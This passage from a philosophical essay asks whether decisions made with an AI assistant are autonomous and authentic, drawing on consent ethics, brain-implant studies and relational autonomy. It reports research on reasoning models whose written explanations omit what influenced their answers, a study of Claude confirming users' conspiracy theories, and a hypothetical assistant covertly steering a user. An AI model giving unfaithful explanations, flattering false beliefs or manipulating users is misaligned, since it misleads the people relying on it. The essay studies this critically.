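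An Austrian case decided in September 2025 was easier. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that an energy supplier confirmed a customer's application, then rejected it about a minute later because of a credit score. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. Other rulings since 2023 have concerned what companies must explain. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court in Wiesbaden faulted SCHUFA for not explaining the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96%.

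How often a reviewer agrees with a score doesn't reliably show whether she has decided anything herself. Imagine two loan officers who each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. One reads every file and agrees with most of the scores, while the other looks only at the scores and approves three applicants by mistake. Their rates of agreement are identical, but a supervisor could tell them apart by slipping in some files with wrong scores, much as Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers.

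The legal test also differs from Zeiser's. A bank manager who had designed the score herself and endorsed every weight would be the author of her refusals in his sense, but the bank would still be drawing strongly on the score. The law protects applicants, who have little reason to care whether a refusal expresses the manager's values. Ana's position is unusual because she both approves the proposal and has to live with it.

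In the Court's wording, Ana drew strongly on the ranking if she would have declined the offer had the two jobs appeared in the opposite order. Her change to one line of the letter is evidence that she read the letter. It is also evidence that she assessed the offer, but only if the line concerned something that could have stopped her from going, such as how often the institute would let her travel home.

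## How much a person must understand of the AI's reasoning

Ana read the letter before she sent it, but she couldn't have learned from it why the assistant had ranked the post abroad first. If she had to understand why for the decision to be her own, hardly any decision based on a modern AI's recommendation would belong to the person who made it, because even the developers of these systems often can't follow how they reach a result.

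### The understanding condition

Medical ethics has the most detailed account of how well people must understand their choices. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) define informed consent as a kind of autonomous action. A patient gives it if she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from others' control. They require understanding, intention and freedom from control for all substantially autonomous actions, so the same requirements apply to Ana.

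Understanding is different from disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation may understand it perfectly without an explanation, and another patient may listen to a full explanation and take in none of it. Understanding is also different from consent that satisfies the rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, who is 19 and gives a kidney to her injured twin after long discussions with the transplant team. She understands what she is doing, but her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21, so her autonomous consent is not legally effective.

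The condition requires only substantial understanding because nobody understands everything about a choice. Some false beliefs matter more than others. Mele describes a person as informationally cut off from autonomous action if her ignorance leaves her no control over whether her efforts succeed. Suppose Ana accepts the post because she believes she can visit her father every month, but the visa allows one trip a year. However well she plans, she cannot make those monthly visits. If she rightly believes that storms seldom stop the trains, and one then does, she has only had bad luck.

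When an AI makes the proposal, there are five things Ana might understand:

- what it proposes, which is three years at the institute on certain terms
- the consequences, such as how often she could go home
- the reasons for the proposal
- the values built into it, such as how much a career counts against a parent
- how reliable the assistant is on questions like this one

To consent to treatment, a patient mostly needs to understand the proposal and its consequences, although *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article that draws on Beauchamp and Childress, also lists understanding the professional's recommendation. Ana clearly needs to know what she is accepting and roughly what will follow, but it is less clear that she needs to know how her adviser reached its view.

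### The argument from opacity

The case against opaque AI can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A decision is autonomous only if the person substantially understands it.
2. If she bases the decision on an AI's recommendation, she substantially understands it only if she understands why the AI made that recommendation.
3. Nobody can understand why an opaque AI made its recommendation.
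4. Therefore a decision based on an opaque AI's recommendation is not autonomous.

The first premise is the understanding condition. The third premise is too strong as it stands. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) accept that neural networks are hard to inspect directly, but point out that people can still approximate what these networks do. For instance, a method called LIME builds a simple model that behaves like the complex one for inputs close to the case in question, and then explains the simple model.

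The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Faden and Beauchamp's account gives some reason to reject it. They hold that a patient's consent can be autonomous no matter where or how the proposal originated. If a friend suggests the post to Ana on a whim and she then thinks it through, she doesn't need to understand the whim. Likewise, she doesn't need to understand an assistant's reasoning if she examines its suggestion on its merits.

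But a recommendation can be a person's reason for acting as well as the source of the idea. If Ana goes because the assistant ranked the post first, she can't tell how good her reason is without knowing something about what the ranking reflects. The second premise is therefore plausible when a person defers to the AI, at least if she has no other way to judge whether to defer.

### People cannot inspect their own brains

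According to the parity objection, this standard would rule out unaided decisions too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. If hidden causes like this don't deprive people of autonomy, it seems unfair to object to hidden causes in a machine.

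One reply is that a person's experience forms her own unseen processes and can correct them. Ana, a hydrologist, may distrust a reading from a river gauge before she can say why. She learned that distrust over years of seeing when floods came and when they didn't, and the next flood can correct it. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina makes a similar point about habits and social scripts. They influence people's decisions, often without their noticing, but people can in principle revise them, and so can be to blame for keeping bad ones.

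This reply doesn't cover every unseen process. A shopper may slightly prefer whatever is on the right, for example, and nothing in her life is likely to correct that. Ana's assistant has learned from two years of her mail and her corrections, so her life has partly formed it too. The difference is one of degree, and depends on whether a process is corrected by its mistakes. When Ana's hunch about a gauge turns out wrong, the hunch tends to change. If the job abroad turns out badly, she may think differently about working abroad, but the assistant will keep ranking as before unless she tells it or its maker notices.

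The objection shows that Ana can act on a judgement without inspecting the mechanism behind it, but not that she can ignore what the judgement is based on. The shoppers lost nothing by being influenced by position, because the stockings were all the same. Ana could lose three years near her father if a ranking depended on something equally irrelevant.

### Patients cannot check their doctors

The testimony objection starts from the fact that people constantly rely on experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the doctrine replaced an ethos of trust in doctors' decisions with one that put patients in charge of their own care. Patients didn't have to learn pharmacology for this. If they can consent autonomously to treatment they can't evaluate, Ana can presumably accept a ranking she can't evaluate.

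Faden and Beauchamp go further and allow that a patient could autonomously authorise her doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. But they insist that she authorise it, and a patient who goes along with a doctor's orders may only be submitting, like a child who submits to a headmaster's punishment without giving permission for it. To authorise, she has to use her own authority to let another person act, and understand that she takes on some responsibility for what they do. Many people don't see consent this way. In an American survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, 21% of the public said they had no understanding of the term "informed consent", and one of the most popular answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever he thinks best.

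Ana could authorise her assistant in the same way, by deciding that it should choose her next job and accepting responsibility for the result. That would be an autonomous decision about who chooses. But she drifted into relying on the ranking without ever making that decision, so she is more like the patient who submits.

A patient can also question her doctor. If she asks whether he would still advise surgery for someone who lives alone, his answer may show that he had assumed she had help at home. Ana can question her assistant too, but this helps only if its answers are connected to its reasons for the advice. That is not guaranteed with an AI, or with doctors, who sometimes invent justifications afterwards.

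A good track record may help a person when the AI's answers do not. Baum and colleagues concede that a person can sometimes decide sensibly by comparing her own record with the system's. They add that the two records may be equally good, and that records are hard to establish for some tasks, such as finding the best applicant. Ana's choice between a career and a parent is one of these tasks, because she will never see how the other choice would have gone.

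### Explanations that give reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who decides with an AI often needs an explanation of its recommendation in order to be responsible for the decision. They rely on the epistemic condition, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. In their example, Herbert, a personnel executive, could know that he was rejecting April but not that he was discriminating against her.

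In a second version of the case, Herbert has read the top ten applications himself and placed April among the best three, but the program leaves her out of its top three. He has good reasons for his view, such as her work experience and her languages, but they aren't conclusive. The program may be biased, or it may have noticed that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Since Herbert can't tell which, Baum and colleagues say, either keeping or dropping her would be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know which choice would do so.

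Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation adds nothing when the program agrees with Herbert, and that he can't use what it adds when it disagrees. The claim about agreement is exaggerated. Suppose Herbert and the program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time, so Herbert has good reason to be somewhat more confident. When they disagree, each is right half the time. The example therefore supports the claim about disagreement, which is where Herbert most needs help.

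This part of the argument applies to autonomy at least as well as to responsibility, because someone who can't tell which option serves her aims can't use those aims to govern her choice. Ana is in Herbert's position if she was inclined to stay at home before she saw the ranking.

Baum and colleagues recommend an explanation that gives the considerations the system relied on, whether each counted for or against the option, and how strongly. Herbert could then see whether he and the program disagree about the facts or about what the facts imply. In one example, both know that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program no longer counts the degree in her favour and treats the bribe as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, sees it as a sign of useful family connections. Learning only that the program would have recommended April if there had been no bribe wouldn't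 help him much, because he still wouldn't know what role the bribe played.

Babushkina places the duty to evaluate reasons on the person deciding. She describes AI as a plug in moral deliberation, a component that takes over one step in a person's thinking. In her example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and you know only that an image classifier has labeled it as probably a dog. The classifier is very accurate, but all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it relies on the snow to identify them, so it might label a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

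Babushkina thinks that if you ask only whether you could fairly be blamed for bringing home a wolf, you are asking about responsibility too late. You should be asking, while you deliberate, how to make sure that you don't bring one home. You therefore have an obligation to consider whether the classifier's output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If it isn't, you don't yet know enough to decide. An explanation of the kind Baum and colleagues discuss would help, because LIME can highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result, which in this case might include the snow.

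Babushkina concludes that people should never use AI in decisions without some other way of checking the truth. This seems too strict, because if someone had tested the classifier thoroughly on photographs like this one, relying on it would be no more reckless than relying on a thermometer. The duty to evaluate is more plausible than the ban. But like checks on an assistant's reliability, it works better for questions about visa rules than for questions about the worth of a promise.

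### Stated reasons and actual causes

Baum and colleagues specify that an explanation must refer to information that contributed to the recommendation and not be a confabulation. A language model can produce a fluent list of reasons for almost anything, so a list that sounds right may not meet this requirement. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output.

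In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote out before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit what influenced the answer.

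In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions without planted hints. They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked the same question in a separate conversation with the two things reversed. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Contradictory answers like these appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

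Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the first test and very well on the second, but the results are compatible because a model can give consistent answers while something it never mentions consistently influences them. Planted hints are also unusual, and a model might have less opportunity to leave out what influenced its answer when it can solve a task only by writing out the steps. Both experiments tested models from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Still, the experiments show that researchers have to measure faithfulness rather than assume it.

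An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good reason. Suppose the assistant tells Ana that the institute has the best data on glacier-fed rivers, and this is true and matters to her. If she decides to go because of the data, she understands her reason for going, whatever produced the ranking. She is like a reader persuaded by an argument that its author never believed.

The explanation doesn't help Ana if she uses it to judge the assistant. She may infer from the remark about data that the ranking is based on the quality of the research, and so trust it. An unfaithful explanation gives her no information about the values in the ranking or its reliability, and may mislead her about both. Unfaithful reasons can therefore meet the understanding condition when Ana assesses them and adopts them as her own, but not when she defers to the recommendation because of them.

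### Three explanations for Ana

Suppose the assistant ranked the post first mainly because Ana answers the institute's messages within the hour, which it took as a sign of enthusiasm. In fact, she answers quickly because the institute keeps setting short deadlines. The assistant might explain its ranking in three ways.

The AI might give no explanation. Ana then knows that she doesn't know why it ranked the post first. If she treats the ranking as a tip from a stranger and thinks about the post for herself, her ignorance does little harm to her autonomy. If she accepts the post only because of the ranking, she has no idea whether her reason is a good one, and so she is less able to answer to her father for her choice.

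The AI might give a plausible but false explanation, such as that it compared her career with her family life and found that the post served her long-term goals better. If she believes this, it is worse than no explanation, because she now thinks the AI has already weighed her father's interests and has less reason to weigh them herself. People are also prone to accept an AI's confident answers uncritically. She will probably feel that she understands the recommendation, but that feeling isn't a reliable guide to whether she does. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one available action felt less knowledgeable than the others, although everyone had watched the same flights with the same sensor readings.

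Or it might give a true explanation that is too long to follow. Ana receives sixty pages that list four thousand factors and their weights, with her reply times on page 41. The company has disclosed everything, and may satisfy a disclosure rule if she ticks a box to confirm that she has read it. But she understands no more than she did without an explanation. Baum and colleagues warn that too much information can be counterproductive, and suggest giving the most relevant reasons first and the rest on request. They admit that what is relevant depends partly on the aims and knowledge of the person asking.

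Ana would have understood enough if the assistant had told her, "I ranked the post first mostly because you reply to the institute so quickly." This explanation leaves out thousands of factors, but she would see at once that the reason was a bad one. She could also test whether it was true by having the assistant rank the options again without her reply times. If her present job then came first, she would know that the post had ranked first because a few short deadlines had made her reply quickly. She would still have to decide how much her promise to her father mattered.

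## The objection that AI-aided decisions are not authentic

Suppose Ana understands why the post ranked first, has weighed it against her promise and has decided to go. She asks the assistant for a message to tell her father, and it writes three warm paragraphs about gratitude and growth, which she sends unchanged. Her father replies that neither the message nor the decision sounds like her. He thinks she has not been true to herself, though he doesn't think anyone deceived or forced her. Philosophers would call this a complaint about authenticity.

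### Enhancement and the true self

Philosophers developed this objection in a debate about enhancement, the use of medicine to improve people who are not ill. By the 1990s some healthy people were taking the antidepressant Prozac to become more confident or outgoing. The bioethicist Carl Elliott worried that a drug could give someone a better personality that was not his own. In an essay on Prozac, he imagined an accountant in an Illinois suburb who looks at his house and lawn mower and wonders whether this is all there is. Prozac might remove the feeling, but the feeling might be an accurate response to his life. But Elliott also observed, in a passage quoted in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011), that people routinely describe technologies from Prozac to face-lifts as tools of self-discovery.

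The US President's Council on Bioethics made a related objection to biotechnological enhancement in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). Someone who improves by study or training can understand how her own activity brings about the improvement. A drug acts on her directly while she does very little, and the Council feared that this would estrange her from the results.

Applied to AI, the objection runs as follows:

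1. A decision is a person's own only if it is true to who she is.
2. It is true to who she is only if it comes from her own character and activity.
3. When an AI does part of the deciding, it takes the place of some of that character and activity.
4. Therefore a decision made with an AI is not fully the person's own.

The argument depends on what "who she is" means. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, describe two opposed answers. On the essentialist view, each person has a deep and largely fixed self, and living authentically means discovering it and acting in accordance with it. On the existentialist view, there is no such self to discover, and living authentically means choosing what kind of person to become. Ana's father takes the essentialist view when he says that she has never been someone who leaves. Ana could reply, on the existentialist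 view, that she is becoming someone who leaves.

Erik Parens argued in "Authenticity and Ambivalence" (2005) that critics and supporters of enhancement share the ideal of authenticity but disagree about what it requires. Critics start from gratitude for what people have been given, while supporters start from people's creativity in making something of it. Parens thought most of us are drawn to both views and should learn to move between them.

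DeGrazia defended self-creation. As Pugh and colleagues present his account, a project of changing oneself is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because she prefers it, identifies with that preference, and would not on reflection feel alienated by the main influences behind it. The last condition is similar to Christman's test. A shy person who takes Prozac to become outgoing could meet all these conditions.

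Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that this view doesn't help someone who is struggling to work out which of her desires are authentic. She wants to know that in order to decide what to endorse, so she learns nothing from being told that whatever she endorses after careful reflection will be authentic. Pugh and colleagues try to answer this objection by combining the two views. They hold that a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she has that fit together, and that even a radical change can be authentic if she can make sense of it in terms of values she already had. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, and this moves him only because he already thought such a life bad.

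By this standard, Ana's father may be wrong about her. If she spent a summer abroad measuring rivers at nineteen and came home only because her money ran out, then her acceptance develops something that has long been part of her.

### Bublitz and Merkel's reply

Most theories of autonomy rely on some notion of authenticity, so a drug that made people's traits inauthentic would also threaten their autonomy. In *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*, Bublitz and Merkel (2009) find the meaning, scope and value of authenticity too vague to support this objection. They compare several imagined cases of enhancement and conclude that authenticity is not a suitable condition for autonomy and that new enhancers pose no special threat to autonomy. A trait acquired from a pill can therefore be as autonomous as one a person was born with. If she chose the trait for her own reasons,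 it is also authentic in DeGrazia's sense.

This reply is convincing about where traits come from. Nobody chooses her original temperament, so it is hard to see why being original should give a trait more authority. Kraemer resists the further suggestion that "authentic" is just another word for a pleasant state of mind, because people can feel like themselves without enjoying it, and can enjoy a state in which they are alienated.

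### One decision instead of a lasting trait

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* defines enhancements as attempts to improve specific capacities and traits. Ana's assistant may not have changed any of her traits. It contributed to a single decision, which weakens the objection in one way but also makes it harder to check.

It is weaker because we can't tell much from a single decision about whether someone has lost touch with herself. Cautious people sometimes take risks, and we don't conclude that they weren't being themselves. A drug that made Ana bold, by contrast, would also affect her later decisions.

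A decision is harder to check than a trait, which lasts long enough to examine. Pugh and colleagues recommend that patients with brain stimulators consider their changed moods and behaviour with the device on and off, to see whether they embrace the changes over time. For Ana, that would again mean spending some time without the assistant, this time before she answers the institute. Once she has moved, she can no longer isolate the assistant's influence, because her new life will also have affected what she thinks of the decision.

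Pugh and colleagues also distinguish inauthentic traits from inauthentic values. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator gave him unwanted sexual urges he could not control. When the urges passed, he could still judge them and decide whether the relief from his other symptoms was worth it. They are more worried about a patient whom stimulation makes apathetic. If he wants to continue because he no longer cares about the side effects, his doctors can learn much less from his preference. For the same reason, enthusiasm that the assistant stirs up in Ana one evening matters less than a change in the values she would use to assess it in the morning.

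### Three complaints in one

Ana's father could mean that the decision is not like her, that it did not come from her, or that it took her no effort. People often treat these complaints as one, but they have different implications for whether she governed the decision.

A choice made with an ordinary aid can be out of character and still be authentic. Two cups of coffee may give a shy employee the energy to argue with her manager. Therapy often aims to get people to act unlike themselves, and a wise friend may persuade someone to leave a marriage after thirty years of putting up with it. People may later regard such choices as the most their own. Being in character also isn't enough to make a choice authentic. From two years of mail, the assistant could predict that Ana would turn this offer down as she did the last one, and could write the refusal in her style. That letter would be more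 like her than the acceptance, but the resemblance wouldn't make the refusal her own decision.

Judgements of likeness also depend on who is judging. Pugh and colleagues cite a review by George Newman and others, which found that people tend to see someone's good features, especially morally good ones, as their true self. Ana's father admires loyalty, so he thinks the real Ana would stay, while a friend who admires courage will think she would go. Pugh and colleagues warn that people can use talk of authenticity to justify covert paternalism. An assistant that told Ana what "the real you" wants would give its maker an opportunity to do this.

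The complaint that a decision did not come from the person is more serious, but it can't just mean that someone else had the idea. A friend may supply the whole plan, and we usually think no worse of the decision. The complaint has to be about how the idea came to move her. Pugh and colleagues compare Prozac with talk therapy. A depressed patient may feel alienated from her better mood if the drug has left her apathy or her sense of worthlessness unchanged. Therapy engages her reasoning, so she is more likely to find the change intelligible. They grant that other patients say Prozac let them find their true selves. An assistant works in words, as a therapist does, but constant praise of the field station may act on Ana more as a drug would. Her father's objection would then be that the assistant had bypassed her reasoning, and it would be just as strong if her decision were entirely in character.

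The Council was concerned about effort. A helicopter can take someone to the top of a mountain, but she will not have climbed it. Some things are valuable partly because they are hard, but choosing a job is not usually one of them. Ana wants to live well for the next three years, not to prove that she can decide. A single remark from a friend may end weeks of worry, and Ana's decision is no less her own because it became easy. Therapy can be exhausting, but nobody thinks that each further session makes a patient's decisions more her own.

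Effort can still help Ana find things out. If she had written to her father herself, she might have noticed, as she looked for the words, that she had no idea who would visit him. Her effort also matters to him. He took the message as a sign that she had spent time thinking about how he would feel, but it had taken her ten seconds. He may be right to be hurt by that, even if she took great care in deciding to go.

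### What people with brain implants report

Philosophers have looked for evidence among patients with brain implants. The implant most like Ana's assistant only gives advice. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen people in the first human trial of such a device, all of whom had epilepsy that drugs did not control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an algorithm learned each patient's patterns, and a handheld unit warned of a likely seizure with lights or sounds. The patient then decided what to do, such as take medication or go somewhere safe.

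Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. Patient 1, one of the four, did not think it had changed them as a person, but Patient 6 said that the device was like an alien at first, then "it became me", and "with this device I found myself". Patient 4 ignored the signals and carried on as before. Patient 3 felt she had no control, because the unit was "always beeping and always red", and she became depressed. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it did not exist, and now she felt strange all the time, not only during seizures.

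Patient 6's account does not fit neatly into either picture of the self. She said that the device had changed who she was and also that she had found herself with it. Her case also shows how much a person can come to identify with a device that only gives advice. (The BMJ's blog describes the distress of one woman, Rita Leggett, who had to give up her advisory implant when the manufacturer went bankrupt.)

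Neither woman's feelings settle whether she governed her decisions. Gilbert and colleagues interpret Patient 3's distress as a reaction to the device repeatedly reminding her of an illness that she didn't see as part of who she was. If so, she felt estranged by information about her own condition, and people usually need such information to decide well. Patient 6 may have overestimated herself when she said that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that no one can check the accuracy of such accounts, and that six patients are too few to generalise from.

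Deep brain stimulation differs because it acts on the brain instead of advising the patient. Kraemer reinterprets three cases from a French team's study of 29 people with Parkinson's disease. A 38-year-old journalist moved far better after the operation but lost her passion for work and said she no longer recognised herself. Fighting the disease had given her life meaning. A 48-year-old accountant said he had been asleep through all his years of illness and now wanted his old life back. His wife, who had cared for him, preferred him as he had been, "always nice and docile". Kraemer concludes that no general rule connects health with feeling authentic. The couple's quarrel also shows why we should be somewhat cautious about other people's views of someone's true self, since the wife had lost her role when he recovered.

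Estrangement from the device itself seems uncommon. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, reports that only 3 of the 29 patients in the earlier study had difficulty accepting the implant, and one of them got over it by making an artwork from her chest X-ray. None of the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt alienated by theirs. One compared it to an artificial hip that its owner forgets about. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a participant cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. But the evidence is thin. Of the 77 publications in the scoping review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were commentaries, reviews or similar texts, 10 were interview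 studies and only 2 contained quantitative data.

### Authenticity or autonomy

One Dutch patient's case has led to a dispute about which concept applies. According to a 2004 case report by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, deep brain stimulation relieved the man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him too manic to make competent decisions. Without it, he was competent but bedridden. While it was off, he chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

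In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), Kraemer treats the case as a dilemma, because stimulation reduced both the man's competence and his feelings of alienation. If autonomy is competence, he had to give up either autonomy or authenticity. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, weighs the physical benefits of stimulation against its psychological harms. Richter notes that Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy, while Kraemer sees it as a matter of authenticity. Richter finds both this discrepancy and the reliance on one patient's testimony unsatisfactory, and recommends that researchers define such terms before they interpret what patients say. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) rejects Kraemer's contrast, arguing that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. On this view, a doctor who tests only for competence neglects part of respecting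 a patient's autonomy.

Much of this dispute is about words. The man was competent when he chose the condition in which he felt less alienated. His choice looks like a self-governed decision to accept periods in which he would govern himself less well, much like a Ulysses contract. His case is a reason not to equate autonomy with competence at a given moment, but it doesn't show that autonomy also requires feeling like oneself.

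### People who disown what a chatbot wrote

Evidence from conversations with chatbots is closer to Ana's message. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation might lead people to hold false beliefs, make inauthentic value judgements, or act against their values. In one example, a person who cares about a forest but is short of time has an AI draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment does not reflect her position, her action does not match her values, even though they have not changed.

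They found signs that people had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of roughly 50, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once. A language model's summary of this group includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which illustrate what users said but are not their exact words. The true rate is probably higher, because the method detected regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it.

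These people seem to be making the same complaint as Ana's father, but about themselves. It is hard to tell how much of their complaint is about authenticity. Many of the messages had led to rejection, a worse quarrel or the sender being blocked, and a sender whose former partner had replied warmly might have been delighted with the same words. People also say "that wasn't me" about angry letters they wrote without help, and blaming the chatbot can be a way to avoid accountability. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask senders, before any reply arrived, whether the message expressed what they meant, and compare their answers with those of people who wrote their own messages.

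A person's failure to disown something is also weak evidence that it was theirs. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and who had ended relationships or confronted others as a result. Most of them still believed the theories. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with a moderate or severe potential for such harms. People may like a draft when they receive it and reject it a day later, so a single reaction at either time is weak evidence of whether the draft was theirs.

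### Whether authenticity adds a condition

Feeling like oneself can't be a condition of autonomy, since Patient 3 could have made excellent decisions while feeling estranged. Acting in character can't be one either. A person who accepts the arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway may be failing to govern himself, even though, as Richter points out, he may be acting quite authentically.

Pugh and colleagues' version is the most defensible, and it is close to endorsement over time. Ana's acceptance is authentic in their sense if it fits values she has held for years, or if she can explain from those values why she changed. Bratman's policies also connect a person's decisions over time, but Pugh and colleagues consider how the person's values developed. Considering that history is useful because Sally's murderous values then count as inauthentic, since she could not have reached them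 from her own kindness.

DeGrazia also requires honesty, but only part of this requirement bears on autonomy. Honesty with oneself matters because Ana can't govern her life by her values if she misdescribes them to herself. The other part concerns how she presents herself to others, and the message to her father doesn't meet it if it expresses a tenderness she did not feel. But people can govern their choices while being insincere, as when someone decides to send a polite letter to a relative she dislikes. Ana's father can fairly ask for a message in her own words, but her autonomy doesn't depend on whether he gets one.

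Authenticity therefore restates endorsement over time, with more attention to how a person's values developed, and is not a separate condition. It also has the same gap. Pugh and colleagues compare authentic change to rebuilding a raft at sea, replacing each plank while standing on the others. Suppose the assistant first appeals to Ana's love of rivers to get her to work more weekends. It then appeals to her tiredness to get her to phone home less, and later to her wish not to be a hypocrite to get her to admit that home matters less to her than it did. Each step makes sense given something she already valued, and after two years she could explain the whole change without any sense of alienation. If the company chose the steps and their order so that she would end up abroad, the objection is that it steered her covertly. Her father could make that objection even if she seemed to him more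 like herself than ever.

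## When a company controls part of a person's thinking

The company that makes Ana's assistant can change it whenever it likes. In one version of her case, it did so overnight without telling her, which cast doubt on whether her way of deciding was still her own. Some philosophers think the company's power to make such changes affects her autonomy even if the company never uses it.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls relationships between people and AI "layered" because the AI's provider is a third party that shapes them. Theories that examine only Ana's desires and reasoning leave out the provider unless it has already affected either.

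### Relations as causes and as part of autonomy

Relational theories of autonomy hold that autonomy depends on social relations. Feminist philosophers developed them in opposition to the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) describes their two main forms. Causally relational accounts hold that relationships and surroundings can help or hinder people in developing and exercising autonomy. Constitutively relational accounts hold that relationships and surroundings are part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds could differ in how autonomous they are.

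The causal claim is hard to deny, since people learn to reflect and to trust their own judgement from parents, teachers and friends. The constitutive claim is more controversial. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the view of its best-known defender, Marina Oshana. She holds that an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of her life. On her view, a feudal serf lacks this even if he is content, because his lord controls the routine matters of his life. A newly released prisoner may have it even if he would rather go back to prison, because nobody directs him any more.

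Oshana's account is about global autonomy, which is a person's condition over time. Someone who lacks it can still have local autonomy, which is autonomy in a particular choice. Ana is much freer than a serf, since she can cancel her subscription. But the more of her work, money and correspondence the assistant handles, and the worse she would manage without it, the more control its maker has over matters that Oshana thinks a person must control for herself.

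Andrea Westlund also makes relations to other people part of autonomy, but she locates them in the person's own attitude. In her view, autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves answerable to others' criticism of the commitments they act on. She contrasts them with Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who willingly moves to a new city for her husband's job and counts her own friendships as insignificant. The wife may endorse her deference wholeheartedly and so pass Frankfurt's test. But if someone challenges her choices, any answer she gives will rest on her husband's reasons.

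Ana resembles her if Ana answers her father's questions by repeating what the assistant tells her. The assistant would have given her reasons to stay before the update and reasons to go after it. Her answers were not really her own if the update would have changed them even though she had learned nothing new about the post or her father.

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination requires circumstances that let a person make and carry out important decisions, self-governance requires the skills to do so, and self-authorisation requires regarding oneself as having the authority to do so. The update didn't change Ana's skills, but it could impair her self-governance if she had come to rely on the old weights. If she trusts the ranking over her own judgement, she also lacks self-authorisation. In *How Progressive are Multidimensional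 Accounts of Autonomy?*, Marway welcomes such accounts because they allow for degrees of autonomy, but thinks they may still raise concerns for women in the Global South. These accounts also leave open whether someone who does well on only one dimension is autonomous.

### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and nothing forces it to take the other's interests and opinions into account. His example is a slave who has a kindly master but is still subject to his unchecked power.

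Many people could interfere with Ana. Her doctor could lie to her, but he might lose his licence for it, and she can get a second opinion. The company behind the assistant faces weaker checks if it can change the weights without telling anyone and Ana has no easy way to notice.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, a company that is almost certain to leave Ana alone takes away almost none of her freedom. Pettit would answer that she is still free only with the company's permission. The two sides disagree less about real companies, because a company's good conduct today is limited evidence of how it will behave after a sale or a bad year.

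Even if Pettit is right, Ana's acceptance may be her own, as it could be with the idle implant. The company's power reduces her global autonomy, but it undermines this decision only if the company used that power and she relied on the result.

### Five things a provider can do

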